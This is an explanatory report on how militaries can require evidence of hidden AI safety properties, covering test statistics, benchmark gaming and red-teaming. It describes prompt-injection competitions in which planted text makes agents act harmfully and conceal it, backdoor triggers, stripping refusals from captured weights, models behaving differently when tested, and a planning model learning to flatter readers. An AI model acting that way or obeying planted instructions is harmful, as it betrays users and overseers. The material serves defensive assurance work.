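# Assurance requirements for the hidden safety properties of military AI

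## Hidden safety properties and what an assurance requirement does

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs ranging from recognising vehicles in drone footage to drafting plans. Before they rely on a system, they need grounds to believe that it is acceptably safe. Engineers call the work of producing those grounds assurance. This work is straightforward for visible properties, such as speed, range and accuracy on familiar inputs, which a buyer can observe in ordinary use or in a demonstration. Hidden properties are safety properties that a buyer cannot observe in either way, such as how a system responds to someone trying to abuse it or how it behaves in untried conditions. An assurance requirement is a binding demand that someone produce evidence about a stated property before or during a system's use.

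A military might have a drone with a target-recognition model, which a supplier has trained on labelled images to pick out armoured vehicles. Its planners might also use a large language model on a classified network to summarise intelligence and compare possible operations. At a demonstration, an officer can watch the drone model find every vehicle on the range within a second, and can check the planning model's summary against the source documents. Neither demonstration shows whether the drone model would tell a tank from a snow-covered tractor, or whether the planning model would help an insider compile the names of informants.

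Resistance to misuse includes resistance to the insider and to an enemy who captures the drone and tries to use it against its former operators. Behaviour in untested conditions covers snow, smoke and new camouflage for the drone model and, for the planning model, a kind of crisis absent from its training data. Backdoors and unintended objectives both leave a model with behaviour that its buyer never ordered. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a pattern on a vehicle's roof could make the drone model report a bus. An unintended objective can arise without an attacker. If staff rated the planning model's answers during training, it may have learned to favour whatever plan its reader already prefers. Another hidden property is whether people can correct or stop either system once it goes wrong.

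More testing is of limited help. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. (The department, or Pentagon, has also used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).) Outputs are hard to predict and can shift with small changes in the input, some models are opaque, and behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from the cases they ran to those they did not. The guidebook also warns that in machine learning, typical and worst-case behaviour do not move together as they do in physical systems, so a developer who improves the average can make the outliers worse.

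### The four properties in NSPM-11

The US government has named some of these properties. In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the military and intelligence agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions are as follows.

- Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
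- Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", among them circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" when necessary.

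Reliability is the easiest of these properties to observe, since the "given conditions" may be those of the demonstration. Robustness is hidden almost by definition. Steerability concerns internal behaviour, which someone who sees only outputs has to infer. An officer who watches an operator switch the drone off learns a little about controllability, but only for a system that is behaving normally. Resistance to misuse has no definition of its own. The closest defined term is "AI security", the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fits the theft of a model better than the misuse of a working model by a cleared user.

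*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz assessing the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard precise, but he writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" and that the government is the customer of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The standard seems less precise than that, because its definitions contain no number and "a level of performance" could be any level. The White House left contract terms and common test methods to other provisions and later guidance, while telling agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay".

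### Why rivalry wears down hidden properties first

The same engineers have to divide their time between visible and hidden properties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when a worker divides effort between tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory piece rates raise the same worry, because workers paid by the item may make more items of lower quality.

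In the model the worker chooses how much effort to give each task, at some personal cost. The employer sees noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit. The worker then adds effort to a task until the last bit of it costs as much as it earns. If the tasks compete for the same attention, a higher rate on one makes effort on the other more expensive, and the worker moves across. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1. The best rate to pay for it is

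α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure of task 1.

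As an invented example, suppose the measure of task 1 is perfect, so that the denominator is 1, and both tasks are worth 1 to the employer. If the tasks do not compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 1. If C₁₂ is four-fifths of C₂₂, the best rate drops to 0.2. If the unmeasured task is then worth 1.25 instead of 1, the employer should pay nothing for the measured one, however good the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a flat wage is best even for a worker who does not mind risk.

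An AI supplier is in a similar position to the teacher. If it spends a month raising the drone model's score on the trial range, it cannot spend that month collecting images of vehicles in snow, and the buyer sees only the higher score when comparing bids. Under the economic model, an employer who cannot measure the second task should weaken the reward for the first. A ministry that fears a rival will find this hard to do, because delay becomes more dangerous as the rival advances. The Pentagon has recently done the opposite. Liang (2025), in *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, reports that the reforms Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 emphasise speed over other requirements. Members of Congress objected that speed must be weighed alongside cost, performance, lethality and scalability, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets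 Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. That list is sensible, but it doesn't name any hidden safety property.

A similar distortion can occur when developers train a machine-learning model against a reward or score. The Department of Defense's guidebook compares a badly chosen reward to paying office staff by the number of forms they process, which results in sloppy forms. Pressure to improve what can be counted may therefore affect both the firm and its model.

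Once the employer can measure the second task, it can reward both, and a strong incentive for the first no longer has to draw effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion while contracts for home remodelling seldom do, although delays are common for homeowners too. They argue that commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality and can therefore safely pay for speed. A military buyer with a good measure of robustness could likewise keep rewarding fast delivery. Where measurement stays poor, employers tend to rely on constraints instead of rewards. A rule that holds back production until a test is complete is one such constraint.

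The analogy has limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, whereas a weapons programme can run for many years. Workers in the model also do some unrewarded work willingly, as many safety engineers surely do. The tasks need not compete either. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on one makes the other easier, so rewarding the visible task helps the hidden one. More varied training images, for example, might well improve both the drone model's ordinary accuracy and its performance in snow. It is harder to think of a visible benefit from searching for backdoors, so the erosion there is likely to be worse.

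Buyers also face a problem, which *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses for used cars. Only sellers know whether a car is good, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, average quality falls, and buyers offer less. In the paper's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars of quality 1 or below are offered. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At any other positive price, the average car offered is also worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

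Defence ministries keep buying, but a supplier that has paid for robustness cannot prove it and loses to a cheaper bid. Akerlof's remedies are guarantees, brand names, and licensing or certification. Guarantees and brand names work poorly when a defect may first appear in battle, because a refund or a change of supplier then comes too late to prevent the harm. Certification looks more promising. However, unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know the quality of their goods, the developer of an opaque model may not know whether it contains a backdoor. Someone must therefore examine the model, because asking the supplier to disclose what it knows is not enough.

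### From contract to approval

Assurance requirements have to fit into the way armed forces already buy systems. At the Pentagon, military staff first set out what a system must do, and a programme manager turns this into a contract. While the supplier builds the system, developmental tests look for faults that designers can still fix. The armed service's operational test agency then runs operational tests in realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. A Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the programmes on a special list. An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme moves to its next stage. SC Media reports that the Pentagon renamed this whole system the Warfighting Acquisition System in November 2025.

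One step, initial operational testing, is required by statute. Under Title 10, §4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch, until that testing is complete. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and computer simulation or document review alone does not count as operational testing. These rules apply to major weapon systems, so they do not cover the planning model, which is not a weapon, and may not cover a cheap drone.

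### The five parts of a requirement

An assurance requirement must specify five things: the property, a measurable proxy for it, a threshold the proxy must reach, the evidence that will show whether it has, and the consequence if it has not. NSPM-11's definitions supply only the property. The drone model can illustrate all five.

The property is robustness, specifically the drone model's ability to recognise armoured vehicles in conditions that its training images did not cover. Nobody can measure this directly, because the possible conditions are endless. A workable proxy is recall, the share of the armoured vehicles present that the model finds, measured on a set of images that includes unfamiliar weather and terrain. A model that labelled every object an armoured vehicle would have perfect recall, so the testers also record precision, the share of its armoured-vehicle labels that are correct.

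Suppose the buyer sets the threshold at recall of at least 90 per cent overall and at least 80 per cent in each listed condition, with similar figures for precision. (These numbers are invented.) The test set holds 2,000 vehicles, 1,800 in familiar conditions and 200 in snow. The drone model finds 1,710 of the familiar ones and 150 of those in snow. It passes on overall recall, at 93 per cent, but fails in snow, at 75 per cent. With the overall figure alone, the buyer would have approved a drone that misses one in four vehicles in snow. Even a well-chosen threshold can be relaxed later. Pentagon test officials expect AI programmes to trade a shortfall on one requirement against better results than hoped for on another, provided the mission still succeeds. A programme manager in a hurry might therefore offer excellent accuracy in summer to offset the failure in snow.

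The evidence has to come from images that the supplier has never seen, since a developer who knows the test can train for it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out a procedure for this. Developers and testers share one test set so that both can measure the model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent set to themselves, which has no items in common with the shared data and includes examples unlike the training data. The programme manager must give the testers access to the training data, which they need in order to identify such examples.

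If the drone misses the 80 per cent figure, the milestone decision authority could halt production, send the model back for retraining and a fresh test, or approve the drone for use only where there is no snow. The statute requires only that initial operational testing be complete, not that the drone pass, so the consequence has to be set by the requirement itself or by the official who applies it.

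The same steps are harder to apply to the planning model. The Pentagon explicitly left generative AI, which includes language models, out of the 2024 manual until test procedures for it mature. Anyone who wants to require that the planning model resist misuse must therefore first choose a measurable stand-in for that resistance. One candidate is the share of misuse attempts that succeed, though that figure depends heavily on who makes the attempts and how hard they try.

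## What a passed test proves

Once a buyer has chosen a proxy and a threshold, the testers must decide how many trials to run. A trial might be one image for the drone model to label or one attempt to misuse the planning model. A system that passes every trial may still fail later, because the testers may have missed the cases it gets wrong. More passed trials make a high failure rate less plausible, but the number needed rises steeply as the buyer requires a lower failure rate.

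### How many trials without a failure

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p. It then gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A buyer who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs a test that a system failing at rate p would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality turns round:

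n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 trials, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is just over 298. At the same confidence level, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the maximum acceptable failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
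|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The last column comes from adding the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side of the first inequality. Testers have to choose their column in advance. If they plan 299 trials but continue to 473 if they see one failure, the probability that a system that fails on average once in 100 trials will pass rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

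By this standard, finding 14 out of 14 vehicles would be enough to support the drone model's threshold of 80 per cent recall in snow. Claims about rare and serious errors, such as labelling a bus as an armoured vehicle, need far more test images. If a fleet of drones looks at 10,000 buses a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 means ten such mistakes daily. To reduce that to one mistake every ten days, the error rate must fall to one in 100,000, and testers need about 300,000 images of buses to support that claim.

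*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that this system is 95 per cent likely to be acceptable, because that also depends on how likely it was to be acceptable before the test. A good system can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the rate the buyer allows, still has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

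### What the calculation assumes

The trials must be independent, come from the conditions of use, and all test the same system. Independence rarely holds exactly. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one tank are closer to a single trial than to 300. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when to override a self-driving car. They concede that the assumption of independence is "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions.

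Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of the conditions the software will meet, and that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Tests stop being representative when a drone moves from desert to snow, or when an enemy chooses the inputs. If a backdoor's trigger is a particular pattern on a vehicle's roof, a random sample of vehicles will almost certainly not include it, and 300,000 clean trials provide no evidence about it. Someone trying to misuse the planning model will likewise search for the one wording that works. The formula therefore suits failures that occur by chance much better than failures that somebody looks for. It is weaker still if the model can recognise a test, because the model may then behave differently in use.

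The third assumption fails whenever the supplier changes the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the testing used the same version of the software. Even a repair counts as a change. Suppose the drone model mislabels one bus in 299 trials and the supplier retrains it to fix the fault. The testers cannot then run 174 more trials to reach the 473 in the table, because the first 299 tested a different model. Retraining may also have caused the model to mislabel vehicles that it used to label correctly, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

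### Very low failure rates

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper by two NASA researchers, calculates how long it would take to test for such rates. If the probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, a single copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

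Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to track how fast the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote, on the theory that the versions will seldom make the same mistake. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than there would be if the versions failed independently. A ministry that hopes to check one supplier's model against another's should expect the same difficulty, particularly if both models were trained on similar data.

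Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. If an assessor with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for some period without failure, they should give it only a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten.

Many military systems do not need failure rates as low as aviation's. Littlewood and Strigini observe that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than civil users because sophisticated technology also protects them from the enemy. But even failure rates well above one in a billion are hard to demonstrate by testing. A computer can label 300,000 images quickly, whereas nobody will fly 300,000 test sorties.

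### Adding other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied having set any universal numerical limit. The claims an assessor can justify depend on the system and the other evidence available. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is accurate and the results are judged correctly. This matters when another AI model grades a planning model's answers. If the grader misses one failure in five, the number of clean trials required rises from 299 to 373.

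The usual reply to the pessimists is to take into account what engineers knew before the test, as Zhao and colleagues do for self-driving cars. Under the formula above, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as American drivers were in 2013. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than those drivers needs only 69 million miles. One who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, more than under the formula, because the method uses worst-case assumptions for everything the assessor does not know.

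The same method works on a smaller scale. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that the drone model fails at most once in 10,000 trials. If that belief is wrong, the cautious assumption is that the model fails once in 100, the rate the buyer wants to rule out, because a model that failed more often would be easier to expose. The odds that the assessor is right start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so 76 clean trials are enough instead of 299. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure needs 517.

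The result then depends on whether the assessor has good grounds for that 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. On a drone, this might be a fixed boundary outside which the weapon cannot fire. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a planning model that flatters its reader. A supplier's record offers limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that three successes out of three should give an assessor with no other knowledge 80 per cent confidence in the fourth product, and only if it resembles the first three. They thought that combining evidence would help modestly but would not give enough confidence for the most demanding requirements.

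Evidence can also accumulate after delivery. Salako and Muhammad describe staged deployment, in which an operator begins with limited use and extends it as safe experience builds up. Their results show that a log of failures must distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Without that detail, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A military log has the further problem that, after a strike, there may be nobody able to check what the vehicle was.

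### What survives an update

An assessor can still use some old results when a model changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting the first version's design, but has only the weaker belief that the second is probably no worse.

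According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), most assessors handle a change of context crudely, by either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In the paper's worked example, a car moves from winter to the easier conditions of summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper keeps the software the same throughout and leaves updates to future work, so this ratio may well be too generous for a retrained model.

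The White House's instruction to supply the most advanced models "without delay" leaves testers with less evidence about each one. Little of the evidence from one model applies to its successor, and testers have less time to gather more. They can rerun an automated test overnight, but if they use the same questions every time, the supplier gradually learns them.

### When suppliers aim at the test

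The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test score tracks robustness as long as improving robustness is the main way to raise the score. Once a contract depends on the score, suppliers look for easier ways to raise it than improving robustness.

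Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, is a well-documented case. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. An experimental version of its Maverick model took second place, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version was tuned for conversation and was not the one available to users. The released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site's operators complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's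 departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the team had "fudged" its benchmark results "a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, a competitor with its own complaints about the site, but Meta's critics did not have to rely on their word. Testing many variants and picking the best is enough to undermine a result. Suppose a supplier has 27 variants, each of which fails on average once in 100 trials, and runs each through a fresh test of 299 trials. All 27 should be rejected, but the chance that at least one finishes without a failure is about 75 per cent.

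Scores can also lose their meaning without anyone cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models the company probed, including its own, could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some tasks, evidently because those tasks were in their training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores were already climbing and rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, concluded that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some rejected correct answers and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

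### Sealed, rotating and surprise tests

The first defence is to keep the test questions from the supplier, as the Pentagon's 2024 manual does with the testers' independent data. For a planning model, this also means running the test on hardware the supplier cannot monitor, since anyone who operates the server can read the questions. OpenAI recommends protecting test material with passwords and adding marker strings so that developers can filter it out of their training data.

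Each reported score reveals a little about a test, even when its contents are secret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers can fit a model to a benchmark by repeatedly adjusting and retesting it. Testers can slow this by reporting only a pass or a fail and by limiting the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena, which would cap private variants at perhaps three at a time and prohibit the withdrawal of bad scores.

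Rotation means replacing the questions before the supplier can learn them. It also exposes leaks, because a model that has memorised old questions will do worse on new ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems from a competition website only if they had appeared there before 5 September 2021. Rotation is expensive, because a buyer who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and who uses each question once, needs almost 36,000 new questions a year for a model that changes monthly. The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, or nobody can compare the results.

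Neither measure would catch a supplier that submits one model for testing and delivers another, as happened in effect with Maverick. To catch this, testers need to take a copy from a fielded drone or a working network, without warning, and retest it. They could compare its files with those of the approved version in minutes, which would reveal a substitution or an unreported update. The retest would show whether the change had made the model worse.

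## Red-teaming for misuse

The sample sizes in the last section suit failures that occur by chance, so a buyer also needs red-teaming, in which testers look for weak points as an attacker would and deliberately try to make the system do what it must not do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Computer-security specialists later took up the practice, and AI developers followed them.

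A usable red-teaming requirement specifies whom the testers should imitate, what result they should try to obtain, how much access and time they get, how judges will score the attempts, and what happens to the findings. An order simply to "red-team the model" would achieve little, because two employees could comply with it in an afternoon.

### Setting up the exercise

Suppose a ministry requires a red-team exercise before it puts a planning model on its classified network. The ministry has to worry about three kinds of attacker. An insider has an account and a clearance, and types requests directly. An outsider has neither, but can plant instructions in something the model will later read, such as a web page or an intercepted email (called indirect prompt injection). An enemy who captures a system has a private copy of the model and can alter it at leisure.

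The Pentagon-funded paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends a written profile of each attacker's goals and resources. It argues that AI testers often work without one, so they concentrate on the model and miss easier attacks through the surrounding software. Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI experts neglect insiders, who are the most obvious threat on a classified network.

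The forbidden result has to be specific enough for a judge to recognise. "Misuse of intelligence" is too vague, but anyone can check whether the model has named one of five invented informants in the test files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that set goals of this kind. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents, meaning they could use software tools as well as write text. Each of the 41 scenarios set out an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plant text, and the exact harmful action that would count. In one, the attacker had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it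 out of its summary. A planning model that left an intelligence report out of a summary could do more damage.

Testers should have the same access as the attacker they imitate. The competitors could read the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew which action to aim for. Real outsiders would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, though only for single-turn attacks. Testers playing the insider should have an ordinary account, the manuals and as many turns as they like. Testers playing the captor need the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves.

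Scoring rules can change the measured attack success rate by a factor of two or more. In most of the competition's scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then assessed whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. About 16 per cent of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test, so the published rate was 8.5 per cent. A ministry would presumably want to count every harmful action, whether or not the agent hid it.

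AI judges also make mistakes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier Gray Swan competition, reports that entrants could appeal to human experts at the government institutes. In the laboratory test reported in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a panel of three AI models voted on every apparent success. The vote removes false alarms but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed, so a buyer should also have somebody check a sample of the apparent failures.

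Before the exercise starts, the host organisation and the testers should agree on how to handle the findings. In Sinha and colleagues' scheme, the host defines the scope, protects good-faith testers from legal action and agrees when they may publish. The testers keep to those rules, demonstrate each fault and argue for its seriousness. Many AI faults have no known fix, so the host may have to add protection around the model instead of repairing it. Majumdar and colleagues say the exercise is merely performative unless the host tracks, ranks and deals with each fault, then verifies that the remedy has not caused a new problem.

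Other suppliers may also need to know about a fault. Sinha and colleagues cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still lack good channels for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Pentagon to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and issue voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

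### Success per attempt and success within a budget

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In the 2026 competition it ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing such figures requires knowing what counts as an attempt. Entrants could test attacks before submitting them for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all tries but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, also warn that the rate varies from session to session and that using it to compare different applications can mislead.

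A low rate per attempt gives little protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
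| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even against the most robust model in the competition, an attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of success after 598 attempts. To keep that chance to 5 per cent over 1,000 attempts, a supplier would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 20,000. Testers would then need about 58,000 failed attempts in a row to support the claim, even if attacks succeeded at random.

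The table is only a rough guide, because attempts do not all have the same chance of success. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, as a constant rate would imply. But results for Opus 4.5 varied widely around the average: entrants broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and never in the other 24. An attacker with one particular goal could therefore face much better or much worse odds than those in the table. Attackers also reuse what works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so after a first success the attacker's success rate is closer to 50 per cent than to 0.5 per cent.

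The number of attempts available depends on the attacker. A network can log an insider's requests, and if it locked the account after ten suspicious ones, it would limit the chance of success to about 5 per cent at Opus 4.5's rate. An outsider can plant text in hundreds of documents, and perhaps nobody will notice the ones that fail. Someone who captures the system can try indefinitely. A ministry could therefore allow testers a different number of attempts for each type of attacker and measure how often they succeed.

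In the 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then replayed a selection of the best attacks against 19 models. With a single try per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten tries, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates apply to an attacker who has a collection of effective attacks, not to a beginner.

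Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions in that competition, and direct requests in 5.7 per cent. Security clearances screen the people who type requests, but not the people who write the documents the model reads. The lower rates in 2026, when every attack used planted text, may reflect better models, but they may equally reflect stricter scoring. The two competitions also counted attempts differently.

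### Expert hours and cost

Another measure is how long a skilled tester takes to find a first successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Its testers concentrated on biological misuse and looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. They found one in 10 minutes on the earlier model and in over 7 hours on the later one. That is a large improvement, but the testers have still broken every system they have examined.

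The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Suppliers have put most of their effort into a few dangers that worry the public, and the betrayal of informants is probably not among them. A ministry shouldn't assume that a supplier's best figure applies to the results the ministry has forbidden.

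According to Davies, models whose weights are public are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A captured system is in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitors around it, and that the developer can no longer patch it. For a captured drone, testers would do better to measure how long the enemy needs to extract a working model from the hardware, because refusals will not hold for long after that.

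A requirement for 200 hours of testing means little unless it also specifies who will do the testing. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on their results. An alternative is to automate the attacker and report what the search costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated the price of finding an attack that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The price for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the price above $14,000. An expert who learns from each failure could pay much less than these estimates.

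Graded measures like these also guard against overreaction. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 days after its launch because of one alleged, narrow jailbreak. Yet of the four models FAR.AI tested, it was one of the two hardest to break. If one successful attack is enough to fail a model, every current model fails, and the buyer can't tell which is safest.

### The military-medicine pilot

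The Pentagon has run its own crowdsourced exercises. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) describes one that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office conducted with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts from the armed forces, tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The patients were fictional, and the organisers masked the models' names. The participants produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic biases.

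These participants knew how a military doctor would use such a tool, which a security specialist might not. But they were told to simulate realistic medical work, so the pilot tested ordinary reliability at least as much as resistance to misuse. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an earlier exercise, in the spring of 2024, that offered a cash bounty. A bounty may attract people who are more eager to make a system fail.

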